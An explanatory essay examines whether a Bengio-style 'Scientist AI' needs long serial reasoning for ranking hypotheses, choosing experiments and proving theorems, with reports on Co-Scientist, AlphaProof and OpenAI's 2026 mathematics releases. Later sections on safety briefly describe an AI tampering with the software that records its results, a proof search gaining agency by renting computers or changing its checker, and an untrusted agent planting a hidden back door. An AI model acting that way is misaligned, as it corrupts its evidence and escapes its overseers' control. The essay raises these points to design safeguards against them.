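Wen and colleagues looked for shortcuts by having a language model suggest superficial differences between winning and losing ideas, such as how specialised they were. Across 289 such differences, their system was right 81.3% of the time when the difference pointed to the better idea and 68.5% when it did not, so it seems to use some of these clues without depending on them entirely. On 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, which no model could have seen, it was right 21 times. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the test is too small to be conclusive.

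One case from Wang and colleagues shows how a little inference can improve a prediction. Many past experiments had improved a model by switching to a training method called Muon, so the simple method based on similar experiments predicted that a variant of Muon would also improve Nanochat, another small model. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant worsened its score by 0.036. Claude Opus 5, without any past records, had predicted that the score would worsen by 0.035. Noticing that the change would bring nothing new takes only a step or two, which could fit into a single pass.

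None of these tests required a model to derive a new theory's consequences through a long calculation. They mostly concerned ordinary studies in established fields, where thousands of researchers had already worked out and published what the leading theories imply. A network can store those consequences during training, much as the chess transformer stored Stockfish's evaluations, but nobody has yet worked out the consequences of a new theory. A single-pass Predictor may therefore favour familiar theories as well as those that need little computation, and both biases would put a radically new theory at a disadvantage.

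Luo and colleagues mention a related risk, that scientists might drop a study because a model predicts it will fail. A surprising result from that study could have revealed an error in the literature. A system that ranked hypotheses by familiarity would tend to discourage the studies most likely to correct such errors.

### Ranking by debate and tournament

Google's Co-Scientist takes far longer to rank hypotheses. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a group of AI agents. One agent proposes hypotheses and another reviews them. A ranking agent then runs a tournament, comparing two hypotheses at a time through a simulated scientific debate. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, which rises when it wins. Another agent combines or rewrites the leading hypotheses, and the new versions enter the tournament.

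Across 203 research goals, hypotheses that the system produced later in a run had higher ratings than earlier ones, and the ratings had not levelled off. This doesn't show that longer reasoning makes the ranking more accurate. The system itself judged the matches between hypotheses, and Gottweis and colleagues stress that the ratings aren't based on independent ground truth. The later hypotheses had also been rewritten more, so the gain reflects improvements in the hypotheses as well as any contribution from the ranking.

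Tests of the system's separate parts are more informative. According to Gottweis and colleagues, prompting the ranking agent to debate significantly improved the ranking and reduced positional bias, the tendency to favour an option because of where it appears in the prompt. This suggests that written reasoning can help a model compare hypotheses. But newer reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 received competitive ratings with much less computation than the full system.

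Human judgements gave only modest support. For 11 goals, experts ranked the outputs of four systems from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would give every system an average of 2.5.

Laboratory tests offer firmer evidence about individual hypotheses. Cancer specialists chose five drugs from the system's 30 top-ranked suggestions for treating a form of leukaemia, and three of the five inhibited the growth of leukaemia cells. The system's top-ranked hypothesis about how certain genetic elements spread between bacterial species also matched a discovery that a research group had made but not yet published. These results show that the system can produce good hypotheses, but they are little evidence of how well it ranks them without tests of low-ranked suggestions.

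A tournament doesn't itself need many sequential steps. With 1,000 hypotheses there are 499,500 possible pairs, and a program could compare them all in parallel. A knockout tournament would need only 999 comparisons, in ten rounds. If the Predictor could give each hypothesis a reliable probability, the Scaffold could sort the hypotheses after 1,000 independent passes, without pairwise comparisons. The serial reasoning in Co-Scientist happens within the debates and in the repeated rewriting.

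A debate can improve a comparison by raising a consequence that neither hypothesis states explicitly. It is less useful when finding that consequence requires an exact calculation. In the example of theories A and B, two debaters could argue at length about whether B makes the results likely without working out that their probability under B is 95%.

### Running the calculation outside the Predictor

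The most direct remedy is for the Scaffold to run the calculation and include the result in its question to the Predictor. The Predictor can then still produce each answer in a single pass. Bengio and colleagues (2025) point out that human theories, too, mostly need simulators and other tools to explain data well. The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues lets the Scaffold call additional tools and records the results of computations as facts, which it does not do with people's claims.

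For theory B, the Scaffold could simulate an experiment 10,000 times and find the favoured result in about 9,500 runs, giving an estimate of 95% with a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. The runs are independent, so they can happen at the same time, however long each one takes. The Predictor could then use the 95% figure to calculate the correct ratio of 21 to 1.

The simulation may contain a bug or leave out part of the theory. The recorded fact is only that a certain program produced a certain number, so the Predictor still has to judge whether the program represents the theory. Suppose it gives an 80% probability that the program does, and assigns 50% to each result if the program doesn't. B would still lead A by about 17 to 1. Even if the first probability were only 10%, B would lead by about 2 to 1. A rough simulator can therefore be enough to stop the system from dismissing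 a good theory. But a bad theory would also move ahead of A if a faulty program wrongly reported 95%, so people should first test a simulator on cases with known answers.

The Scaffold also has to choose which theories to simulate, because each simulation may take a lot of computation. If it used the single-pass ranking to choose, B might never be simulated. A safer rule is to simulate any theory that could overtake A if it predicted the evidence perfectly. With equal priors, B could lead A by as much as 35 to 1, so the Scaffold should simulate it. A theory with one ten-thousandth of A's prior could not catch up on these ten results, so the Scaffold could safely leave it out for now. This rule needs only the priors and A's likelihood, both of which are easy to calculate.

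Simulators can also help during training. Bengio and colleagues propose using the system's own theories to generate artificial data, then training the network on that data to answer questions quickly. The network could then estimate a simulation's result in a single pass, at least for theories similar to those in its training. A theory with unfamiliar consequences would still need a new simulation.

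This remedy is most useful in fields with exact theories and well-tested programs, such as orbital mechanics or electronic circuit design. Some calculations remain infeasible even for the Scaffold, such as an exact simulation of a large molecule from the equations of quantum physics. For a new theory, someone also has to write the simulator, which may be a long program, and a person or an AI has to check it.

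Many theories are not precise enough to simulate. A historian may propose that a government fell because its officials no longer trusted one another. No program can calculate how probable the contents of a particular archive would be if that theory were true. Someone has to derive the theory's predictions in words, step by step, using judgement at each step. A model that wrote out its reasoning could attempt this, but it may well fail. The best model that Sehwag and colleagues tested got only about a quarter of its predictions right, and they attribute the failures mainly to errors of fact and logic.

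## Does choosing experiments need long reasoning?

Sometimes the existing evidence fits two theories about equally well, and only a new experiment can separate them. Statisticians compare possible experiments by their expected information gain, which is the average amount by which the result would reduce uncertainty about which theory is true. They calculate the uncertainty, in bits, as

uncertainty = sum over all theories of p × log₂(1/p)

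where p is the probability of each theory. Two equally likely theories give an uncertainty of one bit, and certainty gives zero.

Suppose theories A and B are equally likely, and a test has a 90% chance of a positive result if A is true and a 10% chance if B is true. A positive result raises A's probability to 90%, and a negative result raises B's to 90%. Either way, uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the expected information gain is 0.53 bits. If the chances of a positive result are 60% and 40%, the result moves the probabilities only to 60% and 40%, and the gain is 0.03 bits. Matching the stronger test would take more than 18 runs of the weaker one.

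An experiment can have an unpredictable result and still be uninformative. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which a player has to identify a famous person by asking questions. Asking whether the person is European might yield 0.80 bits of information, because the question divides the candidates fairly evenly and has a clear answer for each. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal might yield only 0.01 bits, because even someone who knew who the person was would find the answer hard to guess.

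The calculation needs few sequential steps. With 1,000 theories and 1,000 yes-or-no experiments, a scaffold needs a million probabilities, one for each pair of theory and experiment. The Predictor can estimate them all in parallel, and ordinary code can then do the sums. Any long reasoning goes into inventing the theories and experiments or working out what each theory predicts.

Mistakes in those predictions also distort the choice of experiment. Suppose a positive result has a 5% chance under A and a 95% chance under B, so the test is worth 0.71 bits. If the Predictor can't complete the calculation for B and estimates 50% instead, the test appears to be worth only 0.21 bits. The scaffold might then choose a less useful test and might never collect the evidence that would correct the ranking of theories.

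### Training a generator of experiments

Nobody can list every possible experiment. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest training a network to generate promising ones. They start by creating artificial examples in three steps:

1. The current generator proposes an experiment, with some deliberate exploration.
2. The Scientist AI draws a relevant theory at random, with more probable theories coming up more often.
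3. It then draws a result that the experiment might have if that theory were true.

For each example, the Scientist AI divides the probability of the result under the chosen theory by the result's average probability over all theories, then takes the logarithm. In the 90% and 10% test, this gives log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85, nine times out of ten, and log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.32, the rest of the time. The average, 0.53, is the expected information gain. A second network, the estimator, learns to predict this average from a description of the experiment, so it doesn't have to go through the theories and results again for each new proposal.

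The generator then learns from the estimator's scores through GFlowNet, a training method that teaches a network to produce higher-scoring items more often. If frequency were exactly proportional to score, the generator would propose the 0.53-bit test about 18 times as often as the 0.03-bit test. It would also propose a variety of experiments instead of repeating the best one.

| Part of the recipe | When it runs | Serial reasoning at use |
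|---|---|---|
| Creating artificial examples | In training | None |
| Training the estimator and the generator | In training | None |
| Generating an experiment | At use | One step per token or component, unless the network outputs the whole design at once |
| Scoring the experiment | At use | A single pass |
| Updating the theories after a real result | After each experiment | Depends on how hard the theories' predictions are to derive |

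As with theories, the Explainer can write experiment proposals one token at a time without breaking the single-pass limit. It could write 100 in parallel, and the estimator could score each in one pass.

But the estimator can become outdated. It takes only the experiment as input, so its scores reflect the probabilities of the theories at the time of training. After a positive result in the 90% and 10% test, theory A has a probability of 90%, and repeating the test would yield only 0.21 bits. An estimator trained before the result would still output 0.53 bits. The designers could retrain it after each experiment or also give it the earlier results as input.

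### Picking the next experiment in one pass

*Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster, Ivanova and colleagues, 2021) trains a network that takes all previous experiments and their results as input and returns the next experiment in one pass. The network learns from simulated series of experiments. In each series, a program draws the true values of the unknown quantities at random, the network chooses each experiment, and the program generates each result. Training adjusts the network to increase the information gained over the whole series.

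In these problems, the order of past experiments doesn't affect the best next choice, so the network can process each experiment and its result separately and add up the outputs. This takes little serial depth even for a long history.

Foster and colleagues compared the network with slower methods that update the probabilities and search for the best experiment after each result. The first task was to locate two hidden sources from the strength of their combined signal, the second was to find out how a person weighs money now against £100 later, and the third was to estimate how fast an infection spreads. The times below are for choosing all the experiments in a series and exclude training. The table gives a lower and an upper bound where the information gained could not be calculated exactly. The information figures are comparable only within a row.

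| Task | Information gained, network | Information gained, slower method | Time, network | Time, slower method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating two sources, 30 measurements | 10.9–12.4 | 8.8–9.1 | 0.05 seconds | 2.5 hours |
| Money now or later, 20 questions | 5.0–5.1 | 4.5 | 0.09 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Spread of an infection, 4 observations | 2.11 | 2.08 | 0.005 seconds | 32 minutes |

The difference in the last row is within the margin of error, so even there the network matched a method that took over 300,000 times as long. When locating sources, it learned to search in a spiral until it found a strong signal and then to take several measurements close together.

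Foster and colleagues suggest that a single pass beat hours of calculation because the slower methods approximated the probabilities poorly and considered only one experiment at a time, whereas the network had trained on whole series of experiments. The slower methods were therefore not an ideal standard. The tasks also had known formulas for the probability of each result, which made it easy to simulate as much training data as necessary, but a Scientist AI would often have no such formula.

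Researchers have since extended this approach. *Step-DAD* (Hedman and colleagues, 2025) is semi-amortised, meaning it leaves some of the computation until the experiments are under way. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (2026) cites it along with ALINE and JADAI, two methods that amortise both the choice of data and the inference from it. Amortising both is close to what a Scientist AI would need, since it has to estimate the probabilities of theories as well as choose experiments.

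### Experiments chosen by language models

Choudhury and colleagues tested several ways for a language model to choose questions in a game of 20 Questions. In their own method, the model lists possible answers and questions. A program then gets the model's probability of each reply for every possible answer, calculates each question's expected information gain, and asks the one with the highest. The table averages their results over six models and three sets of 100 targets (animals, celebrities and things).

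| How the model chose its questions | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Writing the next question directly | 30.3% |
| Reasoning in writing before each question | 39.5% |
| Judging which of the listed questions is most informative | 38.6% |
| Choosing the question that splits the possible answers most evenly | 55.4% |
| Calculating the expected information gain | 70.7% |

Written reasoning helped, but the calculation helped much more. The calculation consists mostly of short, independent queries that could run in parallel, so this result favours a single-pass Predictor inside a scaffold. However, the six models were not trained to reason at length, and newer models might gain more from written reasoning. The calculation also helped less in a second test, in which the model had to learn a person's taste in films.

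The program also checked each possible answer against all earlier replies. Without this check, the average success rate fell to 26.8%. In one game, GPT-4o-mini listed Angela Davis and Rosa Parks after learning that the person was male. Each check is a simple question about one answer and one reply, so it probably needs only a single pass.

*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in ten simulated settings, such as predators and prey, the growth of sea mammals and moral dilemmas. It compared the information gain of each experiment a model chose with that of the best of 100 random experiments. GPT-4o came closest to this standard, but Gandhi and colleagues conclude that all the models struggled. A program that knew the correct formula could meet the standard by scoring 100 random experiments in parallel and picking the best.

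Ordinary Qwen2.5 models predicted results in these settings better than OpenThinker models, which had extra training in reasoning. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that this training was too narrow because it focused on mathematics and code. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether reasoning itself helps. Letting GPT-4o write and fit statistical models did not reliably help either, partly because it tended to choose overly simple ones.

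*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) uses the language model more narrowly, only to propose theories written as equations or programs. Ordinary code fits the theories to the data, estimates their probabilities and chooses the experiment that best distinguishes between them. Some theories describe processes that unfold over time, such as blood sugar after a meal or the firing of a neuron, so the code may have to simulate them step by step, and this serial computation happens outside the language model.

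Murphy reports that this system learned more from the same number of experiments than the methods it was compared with. But in one of three chemistry examples, its error after 15 experiments was 0.115, compared with 0.018 for a competing method.

Murphy's system also addresses a weakness of expected information gain, which measures only how much the listed theories disagree. If every listed theory gives a positive result a 90% chance, the expected gain is zero, even though all of them could be wrong. The system therefore checks how well its best theory predicts new data, and prompts the language model for new theories if the error is too large. A Scientist AI would need a similar check, and perhaps a few experiments chosen for reasons other than expected information gain.

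### Looking more than one experiment ahead

Choosing the most informative experiment at each step can lead to a poor series of experiments. Suppose two genes are each active in half of all cells. Under theory A, each cell has both genes active or both inactive, while under theory B, each cell has exactly one active. Measuring one gene in a cell yields no information about which theory is right, because the gene has a 50% chance of being active under either. Measuring the second gene in the same cell settles the question, so the two measurements together yield a full bit.

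A program that looked only one measurement ahead would give each gene a score of zero. If the weak test from earlier were also available, the program would choose it because it gains 0.03 bits. With time for two measurements, it would run the weak test twice and gain less than 0.06 bits.

One remedy is to score combinations of measurements, but 1,000 possible measurements form about 166 million groups of three, so the work soon becomes excessive. Planning must also allow for later choices that depend on earlier results. With ten possible tests and two results each, looking five tests ahead means considering 3.2 million sequences. A program could evaluate these in parallel, then work back from the last test to the first in about five rounds. As with probabilistic inference, the main obstacle is the total amount of work.

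Training can give a network some of this foresight, which it then uses in a single pass. Foster and colleagues tested their network on using two measurements to find one source on a line. The source was most likely to be near 0 and equally likely to be on either side. The best single measurement is at 0, but the signal strength there reveals only the distance to the source, not its direction. The network learned to measure first at about −0.4, where the source is to the right about 66% of the time, and then to search on the right. Its two measurements together gained more information than two chosen by exactly calculating which next measurement would gain the most.

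The published version of this network can't be applied directly to the two genes. It requires the results to be independent given the unknown quantities, so the state of the cell would have to be one of those quantities. The network would then be rewarded for learning about the cell as well as about the theories.

Language models have fewer suitable simulations to learn from. Choudhury and colleagues' method plans only one question ahead, and they say that planning for the final result would usually take too much computation. Bengio and colleagues' recipe also scores one experiment at a time, but it could treat a whole series as a single experiment. The generator would then need to write longer proposals, and the estimator would need to evaluate how the parts work together.

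### From a choice to a laboratory protocol

In most of these tests, an experiment consists of a few numbers or one question. Gandhi and colleagues note that BoxingGym uses predefined types of experiment and doesn't require models to design one from scratch. A laboratory experiment needs a full protocol, with quantities, temperatures, timings and controls, and many of its steps depend on earlier ones. For example, the amount of a drug to add may depend on how much an earlier step diluted the sample.

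Writing a protocol is therefore a longer sequential task than choosing what to test, and mistakes in the protocol make the experiment less informative. If a protocol has 40 steps, each with an independent 98% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct is about 45%. If a single mistake makes the result random, the test that should yield 0.53 bits yields only about 0.09. Adding a control that reveals when the protocol has failed would raise this to about 0.24 bits, because researchers could ignore the random results.

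The scaffold could have the Predictor help choose a short description of the experiment, the Explainer or a specialist write the protocol, and ordinary code check the quantities. The Predictor could then estimate the chance of failure for each step in parallel. If failure was likely, the scaffold would need to revisit the choice of experiment, because a simpler one might be more informative in practice.

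### A separate check for safety

Expected information gain doesn't account for harm. Creating a mutated virus, for example, might be the most informative way to find out whether the mutation makes it spread more easily. Bengio and colleagues therefore want the Scientist AI to act as a guardrail on the experiment generator. The scaffold should apply this check as a separate limit, so that a large gain in information can't compensate for an unacceptable risk.

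Checking an experiment for safety may need more reasoning than choosing it. A short description can reveal that an experiment involves a dangerous virus, but a danger may only appear several steps into the protocol, such as when two waste products mix. The scaffold should therefore check both the description and the finished protocol, and block any protocol too complicated for the Predictor to assess.

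Bengio and colleagues also warn that a system designing experiments might tamper with the sources of its information. For instance, an experiment could change the software that records the results instead of measuring something in the world. They propose excluding such experiments and treating the AI's own computations as outside the hypothetical world it reasons about.

### When results are slow and costly

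*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution can cost almost nothing, with biomedical research, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. The AI may have to reason about hypotheses and results over days or months.

Choosing quickly matters less when experiments are slow. A survey participant won't wait 2.5 hours for the next question, so choosing it in a single pass is a great advantage. If growing cells takes a month, 2.5 hours is a small delay, and the scaffold can use the time to run simulations or compare thousands of plans. Each answer from the Predictor could still come from a single pass. A bad choice also wastes more time when the experiment takes a month, which justifies more computation before each one.

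Laboratories can save time by running several experiments at once, but the scaffold then has to choose them as a group. Two copies of the 90% and 10% test together yield 0.74 bits, less than the 1.06 bits you get by adding their separate scores, because the information they provide overlaps. If the scaffold chose the ten proposals with the highest individual scores, it might select ten versions of the same test.

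Money and time can also change which test is preferable. Suppose the stronger test costs £50,000 and the weaker one, with its 60% and 40% chances, costs £1,000. A laboratory could run the weaker test 50 times for the same money. If the errors were independent, a majority vote would identify the correct theory about 92% of the time, slightly more often than one run of the stronger test. But if the laboratory had to do the runs one at a time and each took two weeks, all 50 would take almost two years. The recipe by Bengio and colleagues doesn't include money or time, so the designers would have to add them to the score.

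Slow results also limit how much the system can learn from real experiments. AlphaGo Zero learned from 29 million games, while a laboratory that completes one experiment every two weeks gets 26 results a year. The generator would therefore have to learn mostly from results simulated with the Scientist AI's theories. If those theories share a mistake, the generator may learn to avoid the experiments that would expose the mistake.

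## Do mathematical discovery and research on safer AI need long reasoning?

Mathematicians can test an idea without waiting for a laboratory, but they have difficulty finding an argument that works. A Scientist AI could help with four parts of mathematical discovery, and limiting it to a single pass would affect each part differently.

| Part of the work | What a single pass can contribute | What takes more steps |
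|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a conjecture is plausible | A probability based on similar theorems and known special cases | Working out consequences that nobody has derived yet |
| Proposing a next step | A score for each of many candidate steps | Writing the step, one token at a time |
| Finding a whole proof | Judgements about which lines of attack look promising | The search, because later steps depend on earlier ones |
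| Checking a proof | An opinion on whether a formal statement means what its author intended | Very little, because ordinary code can check the steps separately |

### How a proof sketch raises confidence

More data is often unnecessary in mathematics. If a conjecture follows from the axioms, a reasoner with unlimited computing power would give it a probability of 100%. When the Predictor gives it 60%, the remaining doubt is computational uncertainty, but the estimate is still useful if well calibrated.

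The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues uses a proof sketch to illustrate what the Explainer adds. A proof sketch lists the main intermediate claims, or lemmas, and leaves out the details. With a good sketch, the system may become more confident in a conjecture than the network's direct estimate would justify.

For example, suppose the direct estimate is 60% and the Explainer proposes three lemmas that together imply the conjecture. The Predictor gives each lemma a 95% probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, so the chance that all three hold is about 85.7%. If at least one lemma is false, the Predictor gives the conjecture a 40% chance of being true. The combined probability is 0.857 + 0.143 × 0.4, or about 91%.

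Each of these estimates can come from a single pass, and multiplying them is trivial. Writing the sketch is the long part. The 2026 paper counts an average over the Explainer's statements as part of the Predictor's output, so whether this method stays within a single-pass limit depends on what the designers count as part of the pass. Under a strict limit, the scaffold would have to combine the estimates.

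The Explainer must also look for sketches of a disproof. If it proposed only arguments in favour, the estimate would tend to rise whether or not the conjecture was true. The unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, illustrates the danger. Most mathematicians believed arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible, until OpenAI announced in May 2026 that one of its models had found an infinite family of better ones. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thinks belief in the conjecture had probably held people back. A Predictor that learned from the same literature might well have rated the conjecture very likely, and its Explainer might have proposed few sketches of a counterexample.

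### Why finding a proof usually takes a search

A proof of 40 steps with ten options at each step is one of 10^40 possible sequences. In principle, a machine with enough processors could check them all at once, which would take few sequential steps. As with exact probabilistic inference, the obstacle is the total amount of computation. A search avoids most of that computation by using the result of each step to decide what to try next, so its steps have to run in sequence.

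A system that judges single steps well still needs to search. If each step it proposes has a 90% chance of being right, it will complete a 40-step proof in about 1.5% of attempts. It would need 68 attempts on average, or about 2,700 steps if every attempt ran to its full length. The attempts can run in parallel, but the 40 steps within each attempt must be done in order.

A correct sketch helps a great deal. If it divides the proof into four lemmas of ten steps each, the longest chain within an attempt is ten steps instead of 40, and an attempt at one lemma succeeds about 35% of the time. With a checker that detects successful proofs, the system needs about 115 steps in total, and it can work on all four lemmas at once. But someone has to find the right sketch first, which may take most of the effort for a hard problem.

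### Searching with a proof checker

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combines a neural network with a tree search, as AlphaGo Zero does, but it searches over proof steps instead of moves. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a second DeepMind system solved a geometry problem. Together they reached a silver-medal score.

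People first had to translate the problems into Lean. The systems took minutes on one problem and up to three days on others. Contestants have nine hours for all six. AlphaProof also generated variations of the hardest problems and trained on them before solving the originals, so part of the slow computation went into improving the network's quick judgements about one particular problem.

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches for programs instead of proofs. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969 requires. DeepMind tried it on more than 50 open problems and reported that it improved on the best known solution in about a fifth of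 them. Anyone can check the matrix method by expanding the formulas, however long the search took. AlphaEvolve is less useful for a conjecture about all numbers or all shapes, because testing individual examples cannot prove it.

### Results from general reasoning models

By contrast, OpenAI describes the model behind the unit distance result as a general-purpose reasoning model, without special training in mathematics or a scaffold that searched through proof strategies. Such a model does much of its searching in its written reasoning. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model had applied existing tools in an area where nobody seems to have used them before, rather than inventing anything fundamentally new.

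Tests with known answers no longer reveal much about the best of these models. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI began testing its models more widely on unsolved problems after they reached the top of its existing benchmarks.

Answers to unsolved problems are harder to mark. OpenAI submitted proofs to First Proof, a challenge of ten research problems, and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Around the start of August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results from an internal version of Astra and claimed that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least ten years. Experts found faults in these results. Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers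 without properly citing them.

On September 8th, OpenAI published a solution, with a Lean proof, to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team, who found that the Lean code did not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution. OpenAI accepts that its models may have produced two separate proofs.

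The largest release came on October 6th, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

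About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each group has one main result, that leaves about 216 for people to check. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. The independent advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

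OpenAI announced three more results on October 26th. One is a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which limits how fast any algorithm can solve certain logical problems. If the disproof is correct, those problems need less total work than theorists had assumed, but it would not settle how much of that work must be done in sequence. Another is a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with it, so outsiders cannot check it yet.

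### What the computing budgets reveal

Developers have disclosed some figures for the time or money they spent, but each measures something different.

| Work | Disclosed budget |
|---|---|
| AlphaProof and its companion, olympiad problems | From minutes to three days per problem |
| AlphaEvolve, open problems | Thousands of samples from language models per problem |
| OpenAI, ten results of August 2026 | About $2,000 of tokens, either in total or for each result |
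| OpenAI, Navier–Stokes | About 88 hours to find the solution and 17 to formalise and verify it |
| OpenAI, manuscripts of October 2026 | Computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro reasoning for the average result |

The August cost figure is ambiguous. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI as giving roughly $2,000 for all the tokens needed "to find solutions to these problems". Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, read it as less than $2,000 for each problem. The cost per problem could therefore be roughly $200 or $2,000. Willison also notes that OpenAI did not disclose how much it spent on problems the model failed to solve.

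Counting failed attempts could also change the October figure. If each of the 4,000 attempts used three hours, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each of the 372 groups of results. This estimate is rough because OpenAI published the results it considered significant and may have left out other correct ones. Sutherland wants the company to publish the problems the model could not solve.

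None of these budgets measures serial depth. Three hours' worth of computing power could go to one long chain of reasoning or to many short attempts in parallel. OpenAI released only abridged summaries of the model's reasoning, for ten of the 372 groups, so outsiders can't count the dependent steps. It didn't publish the prompts either.

The evidence that long reasoning matters for these discoveries is indirect. The most direct test would be to give the same model the same problems with its reasoning turned off, but apparently no one has published such results for any of them. Written steps greatly improved performance on the much simpler running sum, and every system in the table used either a search or extended reasoning. This makes it unlikely that a single pass could produce such proofs, but it doesn't show how much of the reasoning was necessary.

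### Putting the search outside the Predictor

A Scientist AI could search for proofs even if each answer from the Predictor came from a single pass. The scaffold would keep a list of goals, which are statements that still need a proof, and repeat four steps:

1. The Explainer proposes several next steps for one of the goals.
2. A proof checker rejects the invalid steps and works out which goals would remain after each valid one.
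3. The Predictor estimates how promising each remaining goal is, with one pass per goal.
4. The scaffold chooses the best option and continues until no goals remain.

Querying the Predictor on whether a goal is true helps the scaffold discard false lemmas. But a goal can be almost certainly true and still be as hard to prove as the original problem. To choose among true goals, the scaffold should use a query like "Would this program find a proof within 10,000 steps?" This is also a factual question, about the result of a computation.

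The arrangement tolerates mistakes by the Predictor. If the Predictor rates a useless lemma highly, the search wastes time, but the checker still won't accept an invalid proof. A guardrail lacks this protection, because there may be nothing else to catch a harmful action that the Predictor rates as safe. A mistake in a single pass can therefore do less harm in mathematical discovery than in a guardrail, even though discovery needs more sequential reasoning.

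The Predictor can also stay stateless. In the 2025 design, it starts afresh with every query, so it keeps no memory between queries and gives identical queries the same answer. All the information that accumulates during the search is in the scaffold's list of goals and steps, which people can read but may not understand. Some of OpenAI's October manuscripts were so badly written that Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, called them AI garbage, according to Infobae.

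As the Navier–Stokes case shows, Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that this statement is the one people care about. The Predictor could help by comparing each formal definition with its description in words. A single pass may be enough for a short definition. If a definition depends on hundreds of others, the scaffold would have to divide the comparison into parts, and it could miss a small difference that matters only when the parts are combined.

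### How a search can bring back a goal

The Predictor has no goal in this arrangement, but the search does, because it keeps trying until it finds a proof. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that a scaffold may use an untrusted agent as well as a guardrail, and that the whole system may then be agentic even if the Predictor is not. The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues explains how to turn a Scientist AI into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations back into the next query. A proof search does something similar, with the checker's replies as the observations.

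The danger depends mainly on what the search can affect. A program that can only send proof steps to a checker has few ways to cause harm, however persistently it searches. If it could also rent computers, contact people or change the checker, it could use any of these to reach its goal. The same search procedure would then be much riskier, even with the same Predictor inside it.

Under the 2026 paper's conditions, the system may use a tool only to make its answer to the current query more accurate, and the tool's result may enter the Predictor only as information. The system must not train the Predictor to influence the world through its choice of tools. If a separate network learns which tools to use, its success should be measured by how much it improves the Predictor's accuracy. A proof can meet this last condition because it turns an uncertain estimate into a certain one.

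People must also be able to inspect the criteria the scaffold uses to select its outputs. For a proof search, these could be a limit on computing time and a rule to release only proofs that the checker accepts. Such criteria are harder to write down when the search is for "important" or "useful" discoveries, because the Predictor's judgement would then define the goal, and the search might exploit errors in that judgement.

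The system could learn from its own proofs in a limited way. The design forbids training the Predictor on the effects of its deployed answers during the current run, but allows later observations into the dataset for a future run and treats proven statements as facts. Over several runs, proofs found by slow searches could improve the network's quick judgements, as search did in AlphaGo Zero. The scaffold's choice of problems would influence what the next Predictor learned, so people would need to inspect that choice too.

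Bengio and colleagues leave to future work the full design of an agentic system and the argument that one built on a trusted Predictor would be safe. Their safety theorem therefore covers the Predictor, but not a system that contains it and searches for proofs.

### A safety use that contains open problems

The third main use in the 2025 proposal, alongside scientific research and guardrails, is to help people find out whether it is possible to build a reliably safe superintelligent agent and, if so, how. Bengio and colleagues also want to know whether any assurance of safety could be certain or only probabilistic, and whether researchers could be confident of safety at every stage of the agent's development.

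They would use a Scientist AI because an untrusted agent might deceive the researchers into building something that served its own goals, for instance by proposing code with a back door they could not detect. They also argue that a safe superintelligent agent might be necessary to defend people against a dangerous one, because regulations and treaties can reduce that risk but not remove it.

Research on safer AI is a safety use, but it needs more than quick judgements because it includes some of the hardest theoretical research in the field. Showing that no design of a certain kind can be safe requires ruling out every such design. Ball and colleagues' impossibility results about filters, for example, required long mathematical arguments based on cryptography.

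The 2026 safety theorem illustrates the same difficulty. Given its assumptions, the proof takes only a few lines. The hard problem is showing that dangerous Predictors are rare for a specific harm, and Bengio and colleagues have not formally proved this for any specific scenario. They also leave open whether the safety of one Predictor carries over to several that interact. Working on these questions would probably take many steps that build on one another, including failed attempts that show which assumption to change.

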